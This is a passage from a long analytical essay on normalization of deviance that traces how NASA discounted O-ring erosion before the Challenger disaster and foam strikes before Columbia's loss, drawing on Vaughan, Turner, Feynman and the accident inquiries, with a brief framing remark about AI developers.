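# Normalization of deviance: how field anomalies are discounted to preserve an accepted safety judgment, from Challenger to AI

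## What it means to discount field evidence against a safety analysis

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization officially comes to accept a departure from expected or required performance as normal because nothing disastrous follows from it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term while studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The idea has since spread from spaceflight to medicine, aviation and firefighting.

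In October 2002, during the launch of shuttle mission STS-112, a large piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and damaged a ring on one of the solid rocket boosters. The shuttle's design specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, but NASA's engineers examined the damage and concluded that it posed no threat to flight safety. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), they reasoned that the piece was large and did some harm, but nothing serious came of it, and a hit of that size was unlikely to happen again. Flights continued, and two missions later foam struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke apart on its return with seven people aboard. The case is an example of discounting field evidence because of how the engineers reasoned in October 2002, and that reasoning would have been just as good or bad if Columbia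 had landed safely.

### The basic terms

A *safety judgment* is an organization's accepted conclusion that a system is safe enough to operate, together with the analysis behind it. NASA renewed its judgment before every launch in a Flight Readiness Review, a four-level series of meetings where engineers had to defend their risk assessments. An *acceptance criterion* is the stated limit that performance must meet for the system to count as safe. For tank foam, the limit was in effect no loss.

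*Field evidence* is what people observe when the system is in use, as opposed to what they predicted or tested beforehand. An *anomaly* is an observation that the safety analysis did not predict, or that breaks a requirement on which the analysis relied. A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in serious harm and did not, partly by chance. Anyone with the specification can recognize an anomaly, but identifying a near miss is harder because it requires judging what might have happened instead. The STS-112 strike was plainly an anomaly. Whether it was also a near miss depended on what a piece of foam like that would do to a more fragile part of the vehicle, and NASA had never tested what tank foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

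Some industries present their safety judgments as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The shuttle program's Critical Items List partly served the same purpose. It ranked components by the consequences of their failure and recorded why each was an acceptable risk. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, inference or piece of evidence in a safety case. An anomaly becomes a defeater once someone identifies which part of the argument it undermines, a step that is easy to skip.

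*Discounting* an anomaly means giving it little or no weight against the safety judgment, whether or not there is good reason to. *Normalization of deviance* is the narrower case of discounting that has become official and then repeats. *Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it. It can make a poor decision look sound after a safe return or a defensible one look reckless after a disaster.

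### Vaughan's five-step cycle

In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) uses "normalize" to mean reinterpreting information as acceptable, after official consideration, when it first looked like a signal of potential danger. Editors at AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government health agency, liken this to status quo bias, because people read a warning as consistent with the prevailing belief when it might have been a reason to drop that belief.

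Vaughan found the pattern by reconstructing nearly a decade of decisions about the shuttle's booster joints, whose rubber O-ring seals kept coming back with damage that nobody had predicted. The decisions followed what Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, calls a five-step sequence, and it repeated launch after launch:

1. A signal of potential danger appears.
2. An official act acknowledges the danger.
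3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. An official act accepts the risk.
5. The system goes back into operation.

Outsiders who retell the story tend to leave out the second step, in which the organization logs the anomaly, argues about it and signs a conclusion.

This ordinary-looking procedure becomes hazardous because the fifth step feeds back into the third. When NASA's engineers first accepted O-ring damage, they set a quantitative standard for how much was tolerable, and after a successful mission that standard became a precedent. Reviewers could then compare new damage with damage that had already flown safely, instead of with the original requirement, which allowed none. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern in decisions about foam and compared the engineers' "experience base" to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger deviations from the design.

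Such a standard can drift quickly. Suppose that a specification allows 1 millimeter of wear on a part, but reviewers accept up to 10% more than the worst wear flown so far. If the wear reaches their limit each time, the limit after *n* reviews is 1.1 to the power *n* millimeters. After ten reviews the part flies with about 2.6 millimeters of wear, although nobody has approved an increase of more than 10%. A reviewer who checked the specification would have objected in the first round. Real reviews were less mechanical, and NASA's engineers had an argument for each decision, including a mistaken belief that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed. But the example illustrates what Vaughan found most striking, which is that each decision seemed correct and unremarkable by itself, while the people making the decisions could not see where the series was heading.

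She also describes how the flow of information kept the cycle going. Signals were *mixed* when clean flights followed a damaged one, suggesting that the problem was under control. They were *weak* when the damage was hard to interpret or seemed to come from a freak event. They were *routine* when damage became so common that each new instance seemed to confirm that the engineers understood it.

An organization can dismiss an anomaly that resembles earlier ones (a routine signal) because it is familiar, and one that resembles nothing before it (a weak signal) because it is unlikely to recur. NASA used the second argument to dismiss the STS-112 foam strike, the largest to that date. If an organization allows both arguments, very little short of an accident can count against its safety judgment.

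### Rule-breaking, concealment and gambling

Normalization of deviance can happen while people follow the rules, although the phrase suggests that they break them. Vaughan initially chose the Challenger case as an example of organizational misconduct and picked out three of the most controversial rule violations that the presidential commission on the accident had identified. In the thirteenth month of the project, she recounts, she discovered that the actions complied with NASA's rules. For instance, the commissioners had been angry that a manager kept "waiving" a constraint on launches, which they took to mean ignoring it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had completed an extra review and that an exception was in order.

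Vaughan therefore concluded that conformity, not deviance, led to the Challenger disaster. In "normalization of deviance", the word "deviance" refers partly to hardware that didn't perform as expected and partly to how outsiders see the insiders' behavior. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan describes behavior that outsiders see as objectively deviant but insiders have come to find normal.

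Popular summaries often blur the difference between discounting evidence and skipping procedures. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, for example, describes deviations from norms, in this instance safety protocols, becoming ingrained in an organization. That description would fit a nurse who stops washing her hands because no patient has fallen ill. Hers is a real but different problem, and it is easier to remedy because an audit can catch people who skip a procedure, whereas an audit of NASA's booster decisions would have found the paperwork in order.

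*System Effects*, by Vaughan, attributes the failure of oversight to "structural secrecy" rather than concealment. By this she means that the organization's structure obscured how serious a problem was even when nobody was hiding anything. The commission did find that middle managers had suppressed information, but Vaughan points out that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring damage, and later about the foam. The open question was how they defined the risk. At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the same material was down to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had dropped out.

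The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, said that NASA was playing Russian roulette by flying with eroded O-rings because it had got away with it the last time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison because people who play Russian roulette know they might be about to die, whereas NASA's staff believed their analyses. The Board's account of what people were thinking is better supported. But its objection does not address Feynman's logical point that surviving one flight is poor evidence about the next, even if the people relying on that evidence are sincere.

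Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who objected most vigorously to the Challenger launch, disliked Vaughan's explanation. After reading her manuscript, he told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because an account based on culture and procedure leaves little room for the person who sees the danger and speaks up. The Columbia board used Vaughan's concept throughout its chapter on the two accidents, but added that individuals remain responsible for what they do. The concept explains why a decision felt reasonable to the people who made it, not whether they should have known better.

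### Turner and the incubation of disasters

Vaughan built on the work of the British sociologist Barry Turner, who studied public inquiry reports on accidents and published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. Turner defined a disaster partly by the failure of an accepted safety judgment, alongside the physical damage. He wrote that a disaster involves "the collapse of precautions that had hitherto been culturally accepted as adequate," as quoted in Leadership Reverie (2022), a blog on leadership.

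Turner divided disasters into stages, which the review article *Barry Turner* (2023) describes. At first, people share beliefs about hazards and take precautions based on them. During the *incubation period* that follows, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and nobody notices them or understands what they mean. A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the defenses. Harm follows immediately, and rescuers improvise. Finally, inquiries and new rules bring the accepted beliefs back into line with reality.

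He also asked why the discrepant events go unnoticed, often for years. Sometimes beliefs are rigid, a conspicuous "decoy" problem draws attention away from a larger one, or insiders brush off complaints from outsiders. Information also gets lost in complicated situations, precautions fall out of date so that violations of them attract no attention, and people are reluctant to fear the worst.

Vaughan credits Turner with discovering that disasters have long gestation periods full of warning signs. In Turner's incubation period, people fail to perceive discrepant events or misperceive them, and accounts of it repeatedly use the word "unnoticed". At NASA, however, people measured the erosion, photographed the foam and wrote both up. They still misperceived what they had found, and did so openly, in meetings, under procedures that NASA had designed to prevent this. The problem is therefore harder,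 because better detection alone would not have solved it. It is also mildly encouraging because, as Vaughan remarks, a long incubation period gives an organization more opportunity to step in.

### Why some discounting is correct

Organizations cannot and should not stop discounting anomalies. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle and came back from every mission with anomalies. Before the first flight, NASA acknowledged in a 1981 document titled "The Acceptable Risk Process" that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything possible, and that they would have to decide before each launch whether they could accept it. The Challenger commissioners were astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the charts for the boosters, but those were the only charts they had pulled. Vaughan found the same language on the charts for other components throughout the program. More than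 700 shuttle parts were in the same failure-consequence category as the boosters.

Almost none of those accepted risks destroyed a shuttle. NASA also halted launches, sometimes for months, when wiring malfunctioned or when cracks turned up in a part whose failure would clearly end a mission. So the staff were sorting anomalies into grave and minor, as anyone running a complicated machine has to, and in two cases they were wrong.

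Organizations learn through the same steps as the cycle Vaughan describes. Engineers write a requirement before they have any experience, field evidence shows that it is stricter than it needs to be, and they relax it. To the people involved, this looks much like the early stages of a slide toward disaster. Going back to the original requirement every time would stop the slide but also keep the organization from learning.

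Accident records make the two look easier to tell apart than they are. *Barry Turner* quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow's observation that investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Many engineering teams have presumably accepted an anomaly on reasoning no better than NASA's and had no accident. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with knowledge that came later.

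Any test for whether discounting was justified should use only what people could have known at the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that engineers understood what was happening with both the O-rings and the foam, but never why. This suggests that the difference may be whether people can explain an anomaly's cause. A causal explanation can be tested and found wrong before an accident, whereas the argument that the shuttle came back safely the last time can be refuted only by the loss of a shuttle. This criterion seems promising, but two accidents at one agency are thin evidence for a general rule.

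Accident records from the Challenger and Columbia shuttles and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner show in detail how people reasoned from one anomaly to the next, but readers already know the outcome, and hindsight may bias their interpretation. Experiments can hold a decision fixed and vary its outcome to measure how much a lucky escape changes people's judgment, and studies of incident statistics can look for the same effect outside the laboratory. Probability theory can show how far a given run of anomalies and successes should change an estimate of risk, which neither the experiments nor the incident studies can establish. Safety-case theory covers the structure of the safety argument and the conditions under which a reply to an anomaly adequately answers it.

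The newest material concerns companies that develop artificial intelligence. They also release systems whose behavior they cannot fully predict, and then have to decide how to interpret unexpected behavior. Public statements and incident reports can show what a developer observed, what it said about it and what it did next, but they are less useful for showing why it responded that way. Vaughan had more than 122,000 pages of NASA's internal documents to work from, and outside researchers have no comparable archive for any AI company.

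## Accident records: O-ring erosion before the loss of Challenger

The record of the shuttle's booster seals begins with a water-pressure test in 1977 and ends with a telephone conference on the night before Challenger's last launch. Much of it survives in the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers. The commission questioned the main participants and quoted their memos at length. The participants worked for either Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA, or Morton Thiokol, the Utah contractor that designed and built them.

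### How the joint worked

Each booster motor consisted of four steel segments that workers stacked at the launch site. Engineers called the connections between the segments *field joints*. A tongue on the rim of one segment (the tang) fitted into a slot on the rim of the next (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches (about 7 millimeters) thick, ran around the joint and closed the narrow gap between the metal surfaces. A similar pair sealed the joint between the motor case and the nozzle.

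Putty filled the space between the burning propellant and the O-rings. According to the commission, the designers intended it to keep combustion gas off the rings and to help push the primary ring into place. When the motor lit, gas would press on the putty, which would compress the air behind it like a piston, and that air would force the primary ring into the gap. This had to happen in a fraction of a second, because the same pressure also widened the gap. If the ring moved too late, hot gas could rush past it, leaving only the secondary ring to stop the leak.

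Thiokol had adapted the joint from the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. Tightly fitted insulation protected the Titan joint's single O-ring from the main force of the gas, but the ring in Thiokol's joint had to withstand that force. The designers also lengthened the tang to make room for a second O-ring as a backup. The longer tang bent more easily under pressure, and this bending later helped make the backup unreliable.

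The safety judgment about this joint rested on two claims, that hot gas would not touch the rings and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. The second claim was subject to a written rule that most shuttle systems be at least "fail-safe", able to suffer a failure and still complete the mission successfully. Over the next nine years, evidence emerged against both claims, and people often defended one by relying on the other.

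### Losing the backup, 1977 to 1983

In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a steel case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The case held, but instruments at a joint showed the tang and clevis bending away from each other, although the design analysis had predicted that pressure would squeeze them together. A Thiokol supervisor put the opening at up to 52 thousandths of an inch. Engineers called this effect *joint rotation*. It widened the gap just when the O-rings had to seal it.

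Thiokol's engineers reported the result, doubted that it would cause significant problems and scheduled no test to find out. Marshall's engineers were far more worried. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos for his branch chief, John Miller, to sign. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and the second, a year later, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The commission could find no reply to Miller. Ray also took the measurements to two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one thought the joint needed a different type of seal.

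In 1980, a committee set up by NASA to check the whole shuttle before its first flight asked for full-scale tests of the joint, including one with an O-ring removed. The program's managers replied that larger rings, thicker shims and the tests already done or scheduled were enough. That November, NASA listed the joint as category 1R on its Critical Items List. The "1" meant that a total failure could destroy the vehicle, and the "R" meant that there was a backup. But the engineers who wrote the entry admitted in it that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the motor had passed about 40% of its maximum pressure.

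More tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the second O-ring would not work as a backup, and in December they changed the joint's criticality rating from 1R to 1, removing the "R" for "redundant". The joint now broke the fail-safe rule, so the program needed a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. The justification cited the Titan rocket's history and tests suggesting that one ring was enough. Weeks recalled that people in the program thought of the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

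Few of the managers involved seem to have believed the new classification. Glynn Lunney, who was running the shuttle program when it approved the waiver, thought there would be two working seals except when the dimensions of the parts added up badly. Three managers at Marshall shared his view, although nobody had written that condition into the list or the waiver. Documents at both Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R, the old classification, long afterward.

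### Erosion acquires a limit, 1981 to 1984

Meanwhile, after the second flight, STS-2, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. No recovered booster ever showed deeper erosion of a primary ring in a field joint. Nobody raised the erosion at the headquarters review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected *blow holes*, small channels in the putty through which a jet of gas could reach one spot on the ring, and later tests supported this explanation.

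Thiokol set a numerical limit on erosion only after the tenth flight, in February 1984, which NASA called 41-B under a new numbering scheme. Gas had eroded one ring in a field joint and another in a nozzle joint. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), about three times the pressure in the motor. The commission traced the phrase "maximum possible" erosion to a briefing on this analysis. Marshall's problem report for 41-B listed no remedial action, and on March 30 headquarters agreed to fly the next mission while accepting that some erosion might occur, although the rings were not designed to be exposed to hot gas.

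Some engineers objected at the time. Keith Coates at Marshall complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal and called its plans to solve the problem "very weak". George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, pointed out that if gas burned through the first ring, it would reach the second through a similar hole. NASA's deputy administrator ordered a formal review of the joint. Thiokol's answer was due by the end of May 1984, but the company did not complete it until August 1985.

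The engineers learned that a preflight leak check was contributing to the damage. Before each flight, technicians tested the rings by pumping air into the space between them. At low pressure the putty could hold the air by itself and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 psi. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which gave the gas a path to the rings. The commission later found damage at the nozzle joint on 12% of flights when the check used 50 psi, 56% at 100 psi and 88% at 200 psi. The engineers knew the test opened these paths but kept using it because a ring that didn't seal at all seemed worse than one with a groove burned into it.

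That was a defensible tradeoff, and it complicates the idea that a good causal explanation separates sound discounting from unsound. Thiokol had a mechanism, tests of it, and a pattern in the flight data that fitted it. But it had no reliable upper bound on the damage, because it could not predict how large a hole would form or how strong a jet would pass through it. It had also studied only one way a ring could erode.

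### Cold weather and a seal that never sealed, 1985

The second way became clear after mission 51-C, which launched on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at an estimated 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest up to then. For the first time, hot gas had got past a primary ring in a field joint and left soot behind it. In one joint the grease between the rings was black along an arc of 110 degrees. A secondary ring also showed heat damage, which nobody had seen before.

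Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly explained to the commission why this alarmed him. In *impingement erosion*, a jet of gas strikes a ring that has already sealed. In *blow-by*, gas streams around a ring that hasn't sealed yet and erodes the rubber much faster. The limit of 0.090 inches applied only to impingement erosion.

Thiokol's engineers told Marshall in February that low temperature had made blow-by more likely, that the cold spell was the worst temperature change in Florida's history, and that the next flight could behave the same way but the condition was acceptable. Their chart, which an engineer quotes in the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, began by describing the damage as consistent with the "erosion data base", which grew with each damaged ring recovered. By the time the 18-page analysis reached headquarters, it had been reduced to one chart that did not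 mention temperature. That chart listed the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and "redundancy", two years after NASA had officially stopped relying on the second ring.

Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. A booster joint has to seal within about six tenths of a second. The bench apparatus was not a real joint, but the results gave Boisjoly a physical reason to think that cold mattered. Thiokol sent them to Marshall in August 1985.

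Before then, the engineers had a clear warning from a flight in mild weather, mission 51-B in April 1985. When Thiokol opened one of the mission's nozzle joints on June 25, it found that the primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring held, but gas had eroded it by 0.032 inches. Thiokol had by then lowered its predicted maximum for primary erosion to 0.070 inches, and the actual erosion was well over twice that.

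Thiokol and Marshall blamed the leak check. Technicians had tested that nozzle joint at only 100 psi, and the putty had probably masked a ring that could not seal. Thiokol and Marshall expected a 200 psi check to catch such rings in future. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, said that the predicted maximum erosion still held because it had always assumed a ring that sealed. That assumption meant the prediction had never been the maximum possible erosion. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, objected that if one flight had shown the nozzle analysis to be wrong, the similar analysis for field joints should also be suspect. Mulloy answered that technicians were already checking field joints at 200 psi. They had also used that pressure for 51-C, and gas still got past the primary rings on that flight.

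### A constraint and six waivers

Mulloy took 51-B seriously enough to place a *launch constraint* on the shuttle in July 1985. This formally marked an open problem that someone had to resolve, or show would not recur, before the next flight. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. He understood the constraint to mean that he had to ask whether the latest damage fell within "our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. If both were true, the flight could go ahead. The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but Marshall placed none on the field joints, one of which later failed and destroyed Challenger.

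Officials above Mulloy did not know about any of this. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle program office in Houston, but the office's manager, Arnold Aldrich, was unaware of the constraint or its waivers. Aldrich told the commission that every project also had to send him a list of its flight anomalies for formal resolution, but the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never appeared on the list.

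On August 19, 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the O-ring erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the history alone should have led NASA to fix the joint before the next launch. Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seals the following day. By October its members, one of whom began his report with the word "HELP!", were complaining that the company wasn't giving them enough help.

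In December 1985, Marshall's engineering director wanted long-standing problems closed, and Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring items. When Rogers asked why anyone would close a problem that engineers were still trying to fix, Brian Russell of Thiokol replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986. Challenger therefore flew five days later without any record of a constraint or a waiver.

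### Feynman on the "safety factor of three"

Officials had often said the eroded rings had a safety margin. On flight 51-C, gas had burned about a third of the way to the center of a ring, and in tests a ring failed only when cut all the way to the center, so they claimed a safety factor of three. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman argued that this was not a safety factor.

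He compared the erosion to a crack in a bridge. Engineers may design a bridge to bear three times its expected load without damage, to allow for unexpected loads and hidden flaws in the materials. If an ordinary load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, nobody should say that the bridge has a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing, because the beam was meant to bear three times that load without cracking. The crack is evidence that the engineers have misunderstood the load or the beam, so they can't use the same understanding to predict how far the next crack will go.

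The size of the margin also depended on which figures were compared. Mulloy told the commission that rings had sealed with 0.125 inches missing and that the worst erosion in a field joint was 0.053 inches, a factor of roughly two and a half. His questioner pointed out that the flight reviews had originally compared a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches with a tested limit of 0.095, which leaves about 5%. The larger margin holds only if the next flight does no more damage than the worst one so far, and erosion was so variable that this needed to be shown.

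Feynman found that the prediction came from a curve fitted to data on a similar material. Some data points lay at about twice the value on the curve. If the estimate of 0.090 inches could be off by the same factor, a jet could remove 0.180 inches, far more than the rings had survived in tests.

His argument left room for engineers to tolerate some damage, as they do all the time. The Federal Aviation Administration, he noted, treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure but was considering rules that would give credit for the time a crack takes to grow. Engineers could claim that credit only through careful analysis, using established models within a known range of experience, on thoroughly tested materials. These conditions fairly describe what the O-ring analysis lacked, and they are a more useful standard than a ban on flying with any unexpected damage.

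Feynman found that NASA had also loosened its criteria for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the certified time. Because NASA kept replacing important engine parts, it then applied the rule to individual components instead. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the time at which it had found the earliest crack. Later it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and engineers may already have cured the cracking with a new blade design. The same loosening in engines that caused no accident suggests that the pattern was common at NASA but didn't reliably predict which part would fail.

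### The teleconference of January 27, 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the pad might fall to 18 degrees overnight. Allan McDonald, the company's senior booster manager at the launch site, asked them to work out a safe launch temperature and insisted that it be an engineering decision. The main conference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. The following account comes from testimony to the commission.

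Boisjoly argued that both O-rings could fail if cold delayed the primary ring's seal beyond the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. Until then, the secondary ring could be expected to seal if the primary let gas past. The chance dropped between 170 and 330 milliseconds and was slight after that. Cold rubber is stiff, and he compared pushing a cold ring into the gap to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When asked to quantify this, he said he couldn't. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that the soot on the 53-degree flight was far worse, and he had photographs. Nobody that night compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones, which would have made the effect of temperature much clearer.

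Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. The limit was simply the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and NASA's managers attacked it. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the established case for relying on the first ring. He also protested that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April.

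Mulloy had a point that the number marked the edge of experience and not a tested limit. But he had used the phrase "within our experience base" to justify flying with damaged rings. When Thiokol told him that a launch would fall outside the experience base, he did not accept that as a reason to stop.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes offline and took about thirty. Boisjoly argued again with the photographs and Arnold Thompson with a sketch of the joint, but they stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without polling the engineers. They came back and said that the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching, because the primary ring could withstand three times the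 worst erosion so far and the secondary would be in position if the primary failed. The first reason was the margin that Feynman attacked. The second would hold only if the primary failed early enough, and Boisjoly's main worry was that it might fail too late.

Boisjoly remembered the usual burden of proof being reversed. In an ordinary flight review Thiokol had to show that the boosters were ready, but that night, he said, the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund, a manager, described the same reversal. He had come to think that he had to prove the motor would not work, couldn't do it, and only realized days later that the roles had switched.

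Feynman pointed out in the hearing that no one could have proved that the cold would make the seals fail. Challenger's two boosters had a total of six field joints, and five of them held, so a prediction that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them. Everyone agreed that the evidence was inconclusive, so the decision depended on which side had to prove its case, and the managers put that burden on the people who wanted to delay the launch.

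Nobody told the officials with authority over the launch. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, had suggested alerting Aldrich, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it, and Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level. Challenger lifted off the next morning with its O-rings at about 31 degrees. A field joint in the right booster leaked hot gas, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight.

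### Overruled engineers, followed rules or too much success

The best-known explanation is that managers overruled engineers who knew better. Boisjoly and McDonald both gave this account, and the commission largely agreed, finding that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the commission's view as being that managers had known or should have known of the hazard and failed to inform their superiors. The explanation is hard to dispute for the night of January 27. Boisjoly said that no engineer spoke in favor of launching before or after the break, and Mason's remark about hats is hard to interpret any other way.

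The account of managers overruling engineers fits the earlier years less well. In 1977 the alarmed engineers were at NASA and the complacent ones at Thiokol. Thiokol's technical analyses produced the 0.090-inch limit and the "acceptable" verdict after 51-C. Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions because the secondary ring should seal during the first 170 milliseconds. McDonald signed the December 1985 letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem, although he noted in it that a full solution was some way off. Mulloy himself had imposed the launch constraint. None of this excuses the managers, but the concern about cold that they overruled in January 1986 was a minority view, and engineers had helped form the prevailing judgment.

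Vaughan's account fits those years better. In her view, people followed the rules, and the rules led them to accept more and more. The 1983 waiver is good evidence for her, because officials at several levels signed it and most of them sincerely thought the joint had a working backup. She reads the teleconference the same way, arguing that NASA's reviews gave weight to numbers and that Boisjoly lost because he brought photographs and a judgment. His testimony partly supports her, because he admitted that he had no data to quantify his concern and said he would never take away management's right to decide after hearing an engineer.

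Vaughan's claim of conformity is weaker for 1985. The commission found no mention of the July constraint or its waivers in any briefing paper for a flight review, and Marshall had broken a written requirement by not reporting the constraint to Houston. Mulloy's waivers were therefore not the well-documented exceptions that Vaughan describes. Two participants also testified that the switch in the burden of proof departed from normal practice. Vaughan can reply that those present did not notice the switch, and Lund said that he did not. That shows sincerity, but they could still have failed to follow their own procedures.

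William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, who studied organizations at New York University, argued for a third explanation in *Challenger: Fine-tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988): organizations learn too much from success. People take a run of good results as proof of their competence and begin to treat safety margins as waste. They reduce the margins a little, and when nothing goes wrong they reduce them again, until something breaks. On this account, NASA could have reached the same point even with honest managers and careful paperwork.

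Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights fits the theory that success breeds confidence, as does Weeks's remark about the least worrisome part of the shuttle. There was trimming, too, since the flight that needed the 1983 waiver was also the first to use a lighter booster case. But the theory doesn't explain the earliest and latest events as well. Thiokol dismissed joint rotation in 1977, before the shuttle had flown and had any successes to learn from. And if success had simply bred confidence, the engineers should have been calmest in late 1985, but they were writing desperate memos and working through 43 design concepts for a new field joint.

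The difference may lie in what each group was counting. Officials at headquarters mostly saw missions, all of which had come home, while the engineers in Utah saw burned O-rings and boosters that were getting worse. Starbuck and Milliken's theory describes the officials well but hardly fits the engineers. Vaughan explains how both groups could work under the same official judgment for so long. That judgment held on the one night when Thiokol's engineers recommended against a launch because managers overruled them. With a different manager in Mason's position, Challenger might have stayed on the ground, but the joints and the limits would have been the same. NASA went through a similar sequence with foam, under other managers, before the loss of Columbia in 2003.

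## Accident records: foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

The shuttle's external tank carried liquid hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid oxygen at minus 297. Ice would have formed on a bare tank in the Florida air, broken off at launch and hit the orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew. So Lockheed Martin, which made the tank, sprayed most of it with an inch or two of insulating foam. Workers sculpted thicker pieces by hand in a few places, including the two *bipod ramps*, which covered the fittings that attached the front of the orbiter to the tank. The foam kept ice from forming, but it also came off in flight, in pieces as small as popcorn and as large as a briefcase.

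### A requirement that no flight met

Brittle tiles protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry, along with panels of a composite called reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) on the front edges of its wings. A thumbnail could mark parts of this heat shield. The designers required that the tank shed no debris from its critical zone, apart from the normal wearing away of insulation by heat. They also required the heat shield to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot. Such a weak shield made sense only if the tank met its requirement.

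The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had damaged the orbiter on every flight. After the first flight, in April 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had "a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight" if they had known how much debris to expect, but they learned this only after Columbia had landed safely.

Five years later Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program's manager, told the Rogers Commission about a series of foam strikes. Pieces up to a foot long had gouged an orbiter, and a camera on the next flight had shown that they came from the tank. Engineers had then discussed how much damage they could accept and repair. Aldrich offered this as an example of how well the program managed risk.

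The most serious early warning came in December 1988, when insulation from the nose of a booster, rather than foam, struck the orbiter Atlantis on mission STS-27R. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm, and the commander later said that Atlantis looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. Inspectors counted 707 marks after landing, and one tile was missing. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under that tile, and the commander believed that hot gas might otherwise have burned through. NASA changed the booster material and treated the problem as resolved. Its investigators had also urged the program to look for ways to eliminate debris or limit the harm it did, but the Board found that NASA did little to harden the orbiter.

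NASA also had an estimate of the danger. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback calculated that tile failures would destroy an orbiter on roughly 1 flight in 1,000, and they attributed about 40% of that risk to debris. NASA praised the study two years later but, in the Board's view, did not make full use of it. The estimate covered only tile failures, and the fatal strike hit an RCC panel.

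### From safety concern to maintenance job

When debris did unusual damage, a panel that controlled the program's requirements could declare an *in-flight anomaly*. The responsible office then had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. In practice, offices often closed foam anomalies by applying one of three labels, which the Board took from NASA's own definitions:

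- *In-family*: a problem that NASA had experienced before, analyzed and understood.
- *Accepted risk*: a threat that NASA understood but could not completely eliminate, arising from circumstances unlikely to recur.
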